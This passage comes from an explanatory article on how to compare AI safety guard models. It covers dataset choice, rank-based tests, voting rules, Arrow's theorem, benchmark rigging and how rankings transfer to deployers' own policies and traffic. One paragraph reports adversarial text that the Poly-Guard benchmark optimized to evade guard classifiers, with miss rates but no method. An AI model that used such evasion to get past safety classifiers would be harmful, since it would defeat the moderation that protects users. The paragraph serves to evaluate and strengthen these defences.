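The standard error of 0.062 is calculated as if the nine datasets were independent draws from a larger population of datasets that evaluators could have used. This assumption is convenient but false, because Bassani and Sanchez chose the datasets by written rules that excluded private datasets and those in other languages.

The nine datasets are not independent either. MD-Judge leads on three of the four about hate and trails on both of those about physical safety. Averaging the differences within each of these two topics leaves five values. This raises MD-Judge's lead to 0.044 and its standard error to 0.098 (own calculation from the table of differences above), so the original standard error is probably too small.

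Most people who look at a leaderboard want to know which model is better in general, so the uncertainty from the choice of datasets matters to them. A reader who cares only about these nine datasets can ignore it, because for that reader they aren't a sample of a larger set.

### Leaving out and redrawing datasets

The simplest check is leave-one-out, which drops each dataset in turn and recomputes the average. Here, the order reverses only when ToxicChat is dropped, and MD-Judge was trained on that dataset's training split. The check can miss weaknesses that appear on several datasets. Dropping both physical-safety sets would raise MD-Judge's lead from 0.020 to 0.086 (own calculation from the table of differences above), more than dropping any single set would.

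An evaluator can also rank the models on every subset of datasets of a given size. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, did this with about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. They found similar instability in benchmarks for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. They argue that a method has to do well on whichever benchmarks happen to be chosen before researchers will see it as superior.

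The same exercise on GuardBench's nine mixed sets gives 126 subsets of four. MD-Judge leads Llama Guard 2 in 71 of them and trails in 55, so an evaluator who picked four sets in good faith could have ranked either model higher. MD-Judge leads in 52 of the 56 subsets that include ToxicChat but in only 19 of the 70 that do not (own calculation from the table of differences above).

A bootstrap over datasets works in a similar way but keeps the number of datasets the same. The evaluator draws nine datasets from the nine with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the lead. The spread of the leads over thousands of draws shows how uncertain the original lead is. ToxicChat would be missing from 35% of the draws, and MD-Judge would lead in roughly 62% of all draws (own calculation from the table of differences, using a normal approximation). A bootstrap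 cannot show what would happen with a kind of prompt that none of the nine datasets contains.

### Statistical tests that use ranks

In the t interval above, one extreme difference can dominate both the mean and the standard deviation. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends tests based on ranks for this reason. In all these tests, the sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many items each dataset has.

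For two models, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks of each model's wins. MD-Judge gets 23 and Llama Guard 2 gets 22 (own calculation from the table of differences above), so there is practically no evidence that either model is better. With nine datasets, the smaller sum would have to be 5 or less for a significant result.

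The sign test counts wins and ignores their size. According to Demšar, a model needs to win on eight of nine datasets to be significantly better at the 5% level. MD-Judge beats Llama Guard 2 on only five. It beats Detoxify Original, a small toxicity classifier, on all nine (own count from the GuardBench main results table), so nine datasets are enough to detect a large gap.

For more than two models, he recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the $k$ models on each of $D$ datasets, computes each model's average rank $R_j$, and measures how far these averages are from being equal:

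$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12D}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

On the nine mixed sets, the average ranks of MD-Judge and the four Llama Guard models range from 2.22 for MD-Judge to 3.56 for Llama Guard Defensive. The Friedman statistic is 4.09, or 1.03 in the corrected form that Demšar prefers, which is below the 2.67 needed for significance. Two models would need average ranks at least 2.03 apart to differ significantly, but the best and worst are 1.33 apart (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table).

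The five models may still differ in quality, because a test on nine datasets has little power. He stresses that a result like this means only that the data do not support a conclusion.

### Ranking by points and by majority

Leaderboards can also order models by their ranks on each dataset. Under the Borda rule, a model earns one point on each dataset for every other model it beats. When only MD-Judge, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard Defensive are compared over the nine mixed sets, MD-Judge leads with 11 points, followed by Llama Guard 2 with 9 and Llama Guard Defensive with 7. Without ToxicChat, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 2 tie at 9, and Llama Guard Defensive has 6 (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table).

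Ranks therefore reduce the effect of ToxicChat without removing it. MD-Judge's lead of 0.394 there is worth two points, the same as any gap between first and last place, however small. Without ToxicChat, MD-Judge falls into a tie under ranks, whereas under the average the order reverses. But ranks also discard useful information. On Hatemoji Check, Llama Guard Defensive gains a point over MD-Judge for an F1 that is only 0.004 higher, a difference well within the noise.

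A pairwise majority count compares two models at a time and ranks the one that wins on more datasets higher. It can give a different order from the average. For example, the general-purpose Mistral model with MD-Judge's policy has a higher average than MD-Judge on the nine datasets, but MD-Judge beats it on five of them (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table).

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight such rules borrowed from elections and recommends choosing among them by what the user wants. Plurality, which counts first places, suits users who want the best system on individual tasks. The threshold rule, which favors the fewest last places, suits those who want to avoid bad results. The Copeland rule counts how many rivals a model beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it.

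The next table applies several rules to the five guard models (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table).

| | MD-Judge | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard Defensive | Llama Guard Permissive | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight F1 | 0.724 | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.691 | 0.645 |
| Borda points | 25 | 19 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| First places | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last places | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
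| Rivals beaten by majority | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

MD-Judge comes first or ties for first under every rule, so its lead depends less on the ranking rule than on the choice of datasets. Llama Guard Defensive ranks third by average but last by Borda points and by majority. It rarely scores very low, which helps its average, but it comes last on four datasets.

Rofin and colleagues found larger changes at the top of SuperGLUE. The human baseline does not rank first by average score, but it does under three of their rules. They also searched for dataset weights that would let a system beat every rival by weighted majority, and found such weights for 10 of the 22 systems. They tested their rules on two language benchmarks and one that combines video and language.

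### Arrow's theorem with datasets as voters

None of these rules is free of defects. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to leaderboards by treating datasets as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no rule based only on ranks can meet all four of these conditions:

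- No single dataset always decides the ranking.
- If every dataset ranks model A above model B, so does the leaderboard.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the datasets order those two.
- The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of dataset rankings.

Borda fails the third condition, and GuardBench contains an example. Llama Guard 2 beats Llama Guard Permissive on five of the nine mixed sets, so with only these two models it wins by five points to four. Adding Llama Guard Defensive puts Permissive ahead by 11 points to 10, because Permissive beats Defensive on seven sets and Llama Guard 2 beats it on only five. This happens even though Defensive finishes last with 6 points and the other two models' scores on the datasets stay the same (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table).

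A company could exploit this by entering extra models that its main model beats more often than a rival does. Pairwise majority prevents this because it compares only two models at a time, but it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The theorem does not cover the equal-weight average, which uses the scores themselves. Adding a model never changes how the others rank by average. But averaging requires a point of F1 to mean the same on every dataset, and it doesn't, because F1 depends on the share of unsafe examples in the dataset as well as on the model.

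### Diverse benchmarks are less stable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily rankings change when they should not. For benchmarks that average scores, they made changes that shrink the differences between scores but keep the order of the models on each task, such as giving some items random labels. For benchmarks that use ranks, they added weaker models. They tested seven score-averaging benchmarks and eleven rank-based ones, covering language and computer vision. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more about the order of the models were more sensitive to these changes. None was less sensitive, for its level of disagreement, than a straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task and a benchmark of random rankings would predict.

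GuardBench shows how this can happen with an average. If MD-Judge's advantage on ToxicChat were halved, MD-Judge would still win easily on that dataset, but Llama Guard 2 would lead the average over the nine datasets by 0.002 (own calculation from the table of differences above).

Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings are random. For the five guard models on the nine mixed sets, it is 0.886. Nine random rankings would average 0.889 (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table), so these datasets agree on the order of the five models about as much as random rankings would. They would agree much more if the comparison included the small toxicity classifiers, which do badly on most sets.

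Leaderboard makers can calculate both measures with *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from Social Foundations of Computation. A low diversity score is not a goal in itself. Nine hate-speech datasets would probably give a more stable ranking than GuardBench's mixture, but readers would learn less from that ranking about other kinds of harm.

### When a consistent ranking exists

Arrow's fourth condition demands that a rule cope with every conceivable combination of rankings, but real rankings often have some structure. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examine three kinds of structure under which pairwise majority cannot go in circles:

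- Single-peaked rankings: the models fit on a line, and each voter has a favorite point on it and likes models less the further they are from that point in either direction.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of models splits into two groups, and every voter ranks one group entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which.
- Nearly identical rankings: any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

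The first two guarantees also require an odd number of voters.

Their voters are different metrics on one dataset, such as accuracy and speed, rather than different datasets. They tested mainly on results from MMLU, an exam benchmark for language models, and also on two general collections of machine learning datasets. On MMLU, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

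The rankings on GuardBench's nine mixed sets are not single-peaked, however the guard models are arranged on the line. The obvious arrangement is by how readily they flag, since a dataset with a broad definition of harm should favor strict models and one with a narrow definition should favor permissive ones. But single-peaked rankings never put the middle one of three models last, and MD-Judge, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard Defensive each come last of the three on at least two sets. The rankings also fail the other two conditions. Pairwise majority still puts all five guard models in a consistent order (own check from the GuardBench main results table), which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

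If majority comparisons form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats all others. If none does, they recommend publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Buyers can then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most to them.

### How many datasets a developer must train on to win

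Ranking rules also differ in how easily a developer can win by training on the test datasets. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare this to bribing voters. They assume that training a new model on some of the datasets raises its scores on those datasets and leaves its other scores and its competitors unchanged. They then look for the smallest number of datasets that would put the new model in first place.

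Under the average, the best strategy is simply to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement until the total gain covers the gap to the leader. Under Borda, finding the smallest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software can solve problems as small as a typical leaderboard.

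They counted the datasets needed on two language model benchmarks, MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). They assumed that training on a dataset raises a model's score on it to 100%. The table gives the median number of datasets across all models. Mean win rate is the average share of models that a model matches or beats, and it ranks models in the same order as Borda if there are no ties.

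| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks, because a model has to overtake many rivals on many datasets. Gordienko and colleagues tested no guard models, and they acknowledge that their assumptions favor the developer, since real training on leaked data may help only partly and may lower other scores.

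With only nine datasets and five models, taking the lead by average score is much easier. Under the same assumption of a perfect score after training, each of the four Llama Guard models could overtake MD-Judge by average on GuardBench's mixed sets by training on a single dataset. Under Borda, Llama Guard 2 and the Permissive version would need two datasets, and the other two models would need three. Llama Guard 2 could also win by average without a perfect score if its F1 rose by more than 0.183 on any one set with that much room for improvement (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table).

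A ranking rule's resistance to manipulation has to be weighed against its sensitivity to added models. HELM, a large language model benchmark, originally used mean win rate because its tasks have different metrics. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its newer version switched to the average score in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

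## Whether a lead carries over to a deployer's policy and traffic

A deployer who picks a guard model from a leaderboard is predicting that the models' order on public test sets will match their order on the deployer's own traffic, labeled under the deployer's own policy. Comparing public datasets with one another can't test this prediction, because their labels all follow someone else's rules.

A direct test would run the same models, with the same settings, on both kinds of data and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well they agree. For $n$ models without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

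$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Comparisons of only a few models provide little evidence, because with five models only a perfect match or reversal is significant at the 5% level, and with four models no result is.

Published comparisons mostly use substitutes for a deployer's data, such as custom policies written by researchers or rules taken from real platforms.

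### Public labels and custom policies

Sreedhar and colleagues, whose training experiments compared WildGuardMix with Aegis 2.0, also tested their models on two datasets with custom policies. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA describes settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that allows slurs or a film project that needs graphic descriptions. The next table shows the published F1 scores for the four models they tested without further training, with ranks in brackets.

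| | Public safety sets | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Custom-policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 model | 0.837 (1) | 0.874 | 0.800 | 0.832 (2) |
| WildGuard | 0.832 (2) | 0.604 | 0.755 | 0.688 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general-purpose | 0.774 (3) | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 (3) |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, general-purpose | 0.684 (4) | 0.849 | 0.822 | 0.836 (1) |

The rank correlation between the two averages is −0.4 (own calculation from the table above). The model with the worst public score has the best custom-policy score. WildGuard drops from second to last because its prompt template has no place for a policy, so it classifies every text by the rules it learned in training.

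The correlation is fragile, though. DeepSeek's model leads the Aegis model by only 0.004 on custom policies, and if the two swapped places, the correlation would be +0.2.

Among the 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Sreedhar and colleagues also trained, the correlation is 0.41, below the 0.62 needed for significance. Across all 15 models it is 0.66 (own calculation from the table of main results), mainly because most of the trained versions beat the four untrained models on both kinds of test. Public scores therefore helped somewhat to separate strong models from weak ones, but helped much less to rank the strong ones, whose public scores all lie between 0.828 and 0.848.

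For example, two versions trained on WildGuardMix have the same public average, 0.841. One writes out its full reasoning before giving a label, and the other writes a single sentence. On custom policies, the first scores 0.878 and the second 0.854. A deployer with unusual rules would want the longer reasoning, but couldn't tell from the public average that it helps.

### Rules from named platforms and professions

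*Poly-Guard*, a benchmark also released as GuardSet-X, comes closer to real policies. (PolyGuard, the multilingual guard model, is a different project.) It draws more than 1,000 rules from over 150 documents, including the policies of Instagram and Reddit, reports by financial regulators and guidance from bar associations. For each rule, a language model without safety training wrote texts that break it. A second prompt was then used to make each text harmless with as few changes as possible.

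About half of the items are therefore unsafe, and a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.67. On the Instagram data, the mean F1 of the 19 guard models is 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation (pretending to be someone else). Nearly every developer's list of harms includes hate speech, while identity misrepresentation is mainly a problem for platforms with user accounts. A high average on public hate-speech datasets is weak evidence that a model can enforce a rule against identity misrepresentation.

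A newer model isn't necessarily better on a given rule either. F1 on Instagram's misinformation rules rose from 0.045 with the first Llama Guard to 0.692 with Llama Guard 4. But on hate speech it fell from 0.777 with Llama Guard 3 to 0.734 with Llama Guard 4, so a deployer concerned only with hate speech would have done slightly worse by upgrading.

The next table gives F1 on four of the benchmark's 12 test groups for the six models that do best on messaging. Ranks among all 19 models are in brackets and come from the benchmark's table of results by domain.

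| | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 76.8 (1) | 85.9 (3) | 71.0 (3) | 49.0 (8) |
| WildGuard | 76.0 (2) | 86.5 (2) | 76.4 (2) | 55.0 (5) |
| MD-Judge 2 | 73.7 (3) | 76.9 (5) | 65.6 (5) | 56.5 (4) |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 73.3 (4) | 75.4 (6) | 52.1 (8) | 63.5 (3) |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 (5) | 90.4 (1) | 80.2 (1) | 63.8 (2) |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 69.5 (6) | 85.0 (4) | 66.8 (4) | 64.0 (1) |

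Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between messaging and finance is 0.92, so a messaging company's ranking would be a good guide for a bank ruling out weak models. Among the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.09. These six fill the top six places in nine of the 12 groups, but four different models each come first in at least one group (own calculations from the table of results by domain).

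This probably overstates how well a ranking transfers to real traffic. The same team made all 12 groups by the same method, so a model that does well on this style of synthetic text has an advantage in every group.

Comparing the results with GuardBench avoids that problem, but only five models appear in both. The correlation between their rankings by average F1 on GuardBench's nine mixed prompt sets and on the 12 groups is −0.1. It is this low because of the first version of MD-Judge, which leads the five on GuardBench but averages 3.6 out of 100 on the 12 groups, far below the first Llama Guard's 26.4. Without MD-Judge, the correlation is 0.8 (own calculation from the two benchmarks' results tables).

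A score that low is suspicious, since MD-Judge 2 averages 74.4. The first version may be unable to apply domain rules, or it may have been given a prompt template that didn't suit it. Either way, a deployer can't assume that a model that did well on GuardBench will work in a new setup.

### When the policy text changes

The wording of a policy can change a model's results as much as a change of dataset does. Bassani and Sanchez tested the general-purpose Mistral 7B twice, with its developers' recommended moderation prompt and then with MD-Judge's policy. They note that the two policies overlap substantially in content but differ in wording and structure.

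With MD-Judge's policy, Mistral's score rose on 26 of the 28 English prompt sets. On ToxicChat, its F1 rose from 0.415 to 0.671. It scored higher than MD-Judge on 14 sets and tied on one, although MD-Judge is a Mistral model with extra training for this task. Mistral's average on the nine mixed sets rose from 0.633 to 0.743, which moved it from behind MD-Judge and all four Llama Guard models to ahead of all five (own calculations from GuardBench's main results table).

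The new policy didn't help everywhere. On Do Anything Now, a set of forbidden questions, Mistral's recall fell from 0.810 to 0.574, and it beat MD-Judge on only two of eight conversation sets. But changing the policy alone moved a model from last to first among the six models. A leaderboard rank therefore applies to a model together with its policy text, and a deployer who replaces that text can't count on keeping the rank.

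Bassani and Sanchez acknowledge that they did not test any policy written for a specific use, such as a more permissive one, and that their datasets may lack content that is unsafe only in certain fields, such as finance.

The recall of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard varies widely between datasets. Harsh and colleagues rank the 20B version 13th of 14 by recall. It caught 81% of the HarmBench items and 83% of the StrongREJECT items, which are plain harmful requests, but only 20% of the unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels come from Perspective and not from the policies the model was given. Even on HarmBench alone, it would rank only tenth (own ranking from the table of recall by dataset), so the labels don't fully explain its low rank.

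OpenAI's internal test measures a different ability, applying several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the model's label for every policy is right.

| | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss 120B, general-purpose | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B, general-purpose | 32.1% |

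The 20B safeguard model slightly outscores the much stronger GPT-5 here and beats the general-purpose model of the same size by more than 11 points, so its training evidently helped it follow policies. Accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily poor on this test, because a model that got each label right 85% of the time would score only 44% on five independent policies (own calculation).

The two results are compatible. They suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard follows written policies better than its general-purpose counterpart but often disagrees with Perspective about toxic text. The first finding matters more to a deployer with detailed rules of its own. But OpenAI compared only its own models, so its test can't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard would beat WildGuard or Qwen3Guard on those rules.

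### Reweighting the kinds of harm

If a benchmark publishes a score for each kind of harm, deployers can weight those scores by how much each harm matters in their own product. This corrects for the benchmark's different mix of harms without running any model.

A discussion forum might weight its concerns as 40% harassment, 40% profanity and 20% threats. The next table applies those weights to the recall figures that Harsh and colleagues report by category, and shows the five models with the highest weighted recall. The last two columns are calculated here from the item counts and the tables of main results and recall by category.

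| | Published rank | Overall recall | Recall with the forum's weights | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthicalEye | 8 | 0.603 | 0.816 | 36% |
| Nemotron Safety | 2 | 0.773 | 0.766 | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1 | 0.840 | 0.762 | 46% |
| PoliteGuard | 9 | 0.587 | 0.755 | 54% |
| DuoGuard | 7 | 0.636 | 0.658 | 24% |

EthicalEye, the small toxicity classifier, moves from eighth place to first because it catches 90% of the harassment and 92% of the profanity. WildGuard, third overall, drops to seventh.

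This doesn't make EthicalEye a good choice. It wrongly flags 36% of safe items according to the main results table, or 48% according to the paper's chart of confusion matrices. If 3% of the forum's posts were unsafe, about 93% of EthicalEye's flags would be false alarms even at the lower rate (own calculation). Nemotron Safety catches slightly fewer unsafe items and wrongly flags slightly fewer safe ones.

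False positive rates can't be reweighted in the same way, because safe items have no category of harm. The labels also limit what reweighting can show. Most of the profanity and threats come from RealToxicityPrompts, which was labeled by a toxicity classifier. EthicalEye is a toxicity classifier too, so its lead partly reflects agreement between the two, and the forum's moderators might judge the same text differently.

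A helpline that cares mostly about suicide and self-harm would rank the models differently using the same table. MD-Judge catches 99.4% of those items, ShieldGemma ties for third with 96.0% despite ranking 11th overall, and EthicalEye falls to 13th with 41.6%. But the category has only 173 items, and MD-Judge catches just three more than second-placed Qwen3Guard (own calculation from the tables of recall and item counts by category).

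### When nearly all traffic is safe

Even a guard model that applies exactly the right policy can lose its lead when the share of unsafe content falls. In an invented example, model A has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, while model B, which flags less content, has 0.70 and 0.02. Their F1 scores depend on these rates and on the share of unsafe content.

| Unsafe share | F1 of model A | F1 of model B |
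|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 3% | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The order reverses when about 21% of the examples are unsafe. Many public test sets have a higher share than that, while ordinary chat traffic probably has a much lower one.

On 100,000 prompts with 3% unsafe, A catches 2,700 of the 3,000 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 9,700 safe ones. B catches 2,100 and wrongly flags 1,940. A therefore catches 600 more unsafe prompts but raises 7,760 more false alarms, about 13 for each additional catch. A service for children might accept that ratio, but a writing tool probably would not. B has the higher F1 at this unsafe share, but F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is for the deployer.

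Similar reversals have appeared on real traffic. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, tested small Polish guard models on 3,000 prompts from real users. Górski and colleagues, who have their own Polish model, Baszta, later ran three of those models on four public Polish test sets: cyberbullying (KLEJ CBD), posts that moderators removed from a social network (BAN-PL), translated prompts (PolyGuard-PL) and functional tests for hate speech (HateCheck-PL). The figures below are as published.

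| | Bielik Guard 0.1B | HerBERT-PL-Guard | Qwen3Guard 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on KLEJ CBD | 0.433 | 0.459 | 0.262 |
| F1 on BAN-PL | 0.754 | 0.762 | 0.263 |
| F1 on PolyGuard-PL | 0.475 | 0.816 | 0.766 |
| F1 on HateCheck-PL | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.636 |
| Precision on real user prompts | 77.7% | 31.6% | 11.4% |

HerBERT-PL-Guard beats Bielik Guard on every public set, although by less than 0.03 on three of them. On user prompts, Bielik Guard's precision is more than twice that of HerBERT-PL-Guard. Bielik Guard flagged only 2.83% of those prompts, so about 97% of them were probably harmless. Górski and colleagues conclude that rankings on one kind of data don't carry over to the other.

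Bielik Guard made about 66 correct flags and 19 false ones, and HerBERT-PL-Guard made about 65 correct flags and 141 false ones (own rough calculation from the precision and false positive rates published in *Bielik Guard*). HerBERT-PL-Guard therefore caught about as much as Bielik Guard but would have wrongly flagged about seven times as many users.

The low unsafe share can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't affect false positive rates. On PolyGuard-PL, HerBERT-PL-Guard wrongly flags 7.0% of the safe items and Bielik Guard 19.7%. The order reverses on user prompts, where HerBERT-PL-Guard wrongly flags 4.7% of the safe ones and Bielik Guard 0.63%, so safe traffic looks different from the safe items in that test set.

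The traffic test is still weak evidence about deployers in general. Bielik Guard's developers ran it on private data and judged each model by that model's own list of harms. They don't report recall, so a model that missed most of the unsafe prompts could still look good.

A second comparison in *Bielik Guard* is cleaner because it involves a single model. Wróbel and colleagues found that version 1.0 was too sensitive to text about crime, and they corrected its threshold in version 1.1 without changing the training method or data. On user prompts, precision rose from 67.3% to 77.7% and the false positive rate fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. On *Gadzi Język*, where every prompt is harmful, F1 fell from 0.817 to 0.712, so a leaderboard built on that dataset would have ranked the better product lower. On their own mixed test set, which includes plenty of safe text, the version with the fix scored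 higher than the one without it (0.775 vs. 0.756).

Even a test set that includes safe text can mislead if that text is unlike the deployer's traffic. Using the same thresholds throughout, Baszta wrongly flagged 5.5% of the safe texts in its validation data, 10.2% of the negative items in KLEJ CBD and 85.5% of those in BAN-PL. The negative items in BAN-PL are posts that moderators left up, and many of them are full of swearing. Baszta would be unusable on a site that tolerates swearing, but people running a homework assistant might never notice the problem.

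### A local test in Taiwan

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a closer match between test data and users. The team, from the research arm of the telecom company Chunghwa Telecom, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts from chat logs and a popular online forum. At least two people labeled each prompt selected for annotation. Annotators marked a prompt unsafe only if a filter should block it rather than let the main model answer it carefully.

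On the held-out test prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.676 and its fine-tuned version, TWGuard, scored 0.965. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts. About 69% of those misses were phrased as mock questions in a style typical of Taiwanese forums, which makes an insult look like a request for gossip. Qwen3Guard in strict mode had the opposite problem of flagging safe prompts. Of its 21 false positives, 18 were about politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

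TWGuard was trained on data from the same pool as the test data, which partly explains its lead over the other models. On ToxicChat, it scored 0.645 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.538, so local training helped there too, but by 11 points instead of 29.

The full pool is 7.2% unsafe, close to ToxicChat's share, while the test split is 20% unsafe. If each model's error rates stayed the same, moving from the test split to the full pool would lower Llama Guard 3's precision from 0.84 to 0.62 and TWGuard's from 0.99 to 0.97 (own calculation from the table comparing the two models).

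The unsafe share in the chat logs was far below 7.2%. The screening tools and annotators found only 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012 unique ones, or 0.23%. The rest of the 1,302 unsafe items came from the forum or from a language model that rewrote harmless prompts. If 0.23% of prompts were unsafe, Llama Guard 3's precision would be about 5% and TWGuard's about 53% (own calculation). TWGuard's figure is very uncertain because it made only one false positive in the test. The true unsafe share may also be higher, because people didn't read the prompts that the tools screened out.

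The same test shows how easily a model's ranking by false positive rate can change. gpt-oss-safeguard has the lowest rate of the 14 models ranked by Harsh and colleagues, about 7.2% (own calculation from the main results table). On the Taiwanese data it has the highest of all the models tested, 7.0%. Its rate hardly changed, but the other models' rates fell, with Nemotron Safety's dropping from 31% in the first study to less than 1% in the second. The policy wording also differed, because Chu and colleagues used Llama Guard's policy for gpt-oss-safeguard.

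The ranking can change again when users try to evade the guard model. *Poly-Guard* took prompts that five strong models all flagged correctly and added text optimized to fool guard models. WildGuard then missed 19.8% of them on average, and Granite Guardian 5B missed 92.8%. The rank correlation between the five models' average F1 on ordinary items and their resistance to these attacks is −0.6 (own calculation from the paper's tables of results by domain and attack success). With only five models, this could be due to chance, but a deployer who expects determined attackers shouldn't choose by F1 on ordinary items alone.

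### Using a leaderboard as a first filter

Leaderboards are still useful to deployers, because labeling traffic is expensive and testing 20 models means writing and checking 20 setups. Deployers can use a public ranking to rule out most candidates with almost no work. In the Poly-Guard data, a bank that shortlisted the top six models on messaging would have kept the best six for finance. If it had chosen the messaging winner without further testing, it would have got the third-best model for finance, 4.5 points behind the best. Shortlisting this way is less reliable for specialized needs. Llama Guard 2 ranks second in cybersecurity but tenth on messaging, so the same shortlist would have left it out (own rankings from the table of results by domain).

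A deployer can start by choosing component datasets that resemble the product's traffic. A chatbot operator, for example, can use ToxicChat and leave out sets of social media posts. Artificial Analysis advises operators of high-stakes systems to look at recall on the harms in their own field before average F1, and operators of consumer chat to watch how much safe content a model blocks. A deployer whose guard model only selects content for a slower model to check, as at OpenAI, can accept a false positive rate that would be intolerable if every flag blocked a user.

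The next step is to reweight the scores by type of harm and recalculate F1 for the share of traffic the deployer expects to be unsafe. The recalculation requires recall and the false positive rate, so a leaderboard that publishes only F1 is of limited use. It is sensible to shortlist any model that ranks near the top under several plausible weightings and, if the deployer's rules are unusual, to add a model that accepts a written policy.

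The deployer can then test the shortlist on its own traffic, using the policy text it plans to deploy. A random sample needs to be large. If 3% of prompts are unsafe, a sample of 3,000 contains about 90 unsafe ones, and a measured recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 14 points (own calculations).

Comparing models takes fewer labels than measuring each one fully. If two models both flag a prompt or both pass it, its label can't change which model has more correct flags or more false alarms, so only the prompts on which they disagree need labels. In the example of models A and B, if B flags only prompts that A also flags, they disagree on about 840 of every 10,000 prompts. Labeling those is enough to decide whether A's extra catches are worth its extra false alarms. To estimate how many harmful prompts both models miss,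 the deployer also has to label a random sample of the prompts that both pass.

A deployer should keep part of the labeled sample for setting thresholds, and that part needs to include safe text. Górski and colleagues first fitted Baszta's thresholds on *Gadzi Język*, which has no safe prompts. Baszta then had a mean F1 of 0.700 on that set but raised a crime alert on every safe text they tried. After they refitted the thresholds on mixed data, the false positive rate on safe text fell to 5.5%, while the mean F1 on *Gadzi Język* fell to 0.496. Once the thresholds are fixed, the deployer can compare the models on the rest of the sample. If the sample doesn't separate them, the deployer can choose by speed and cost.
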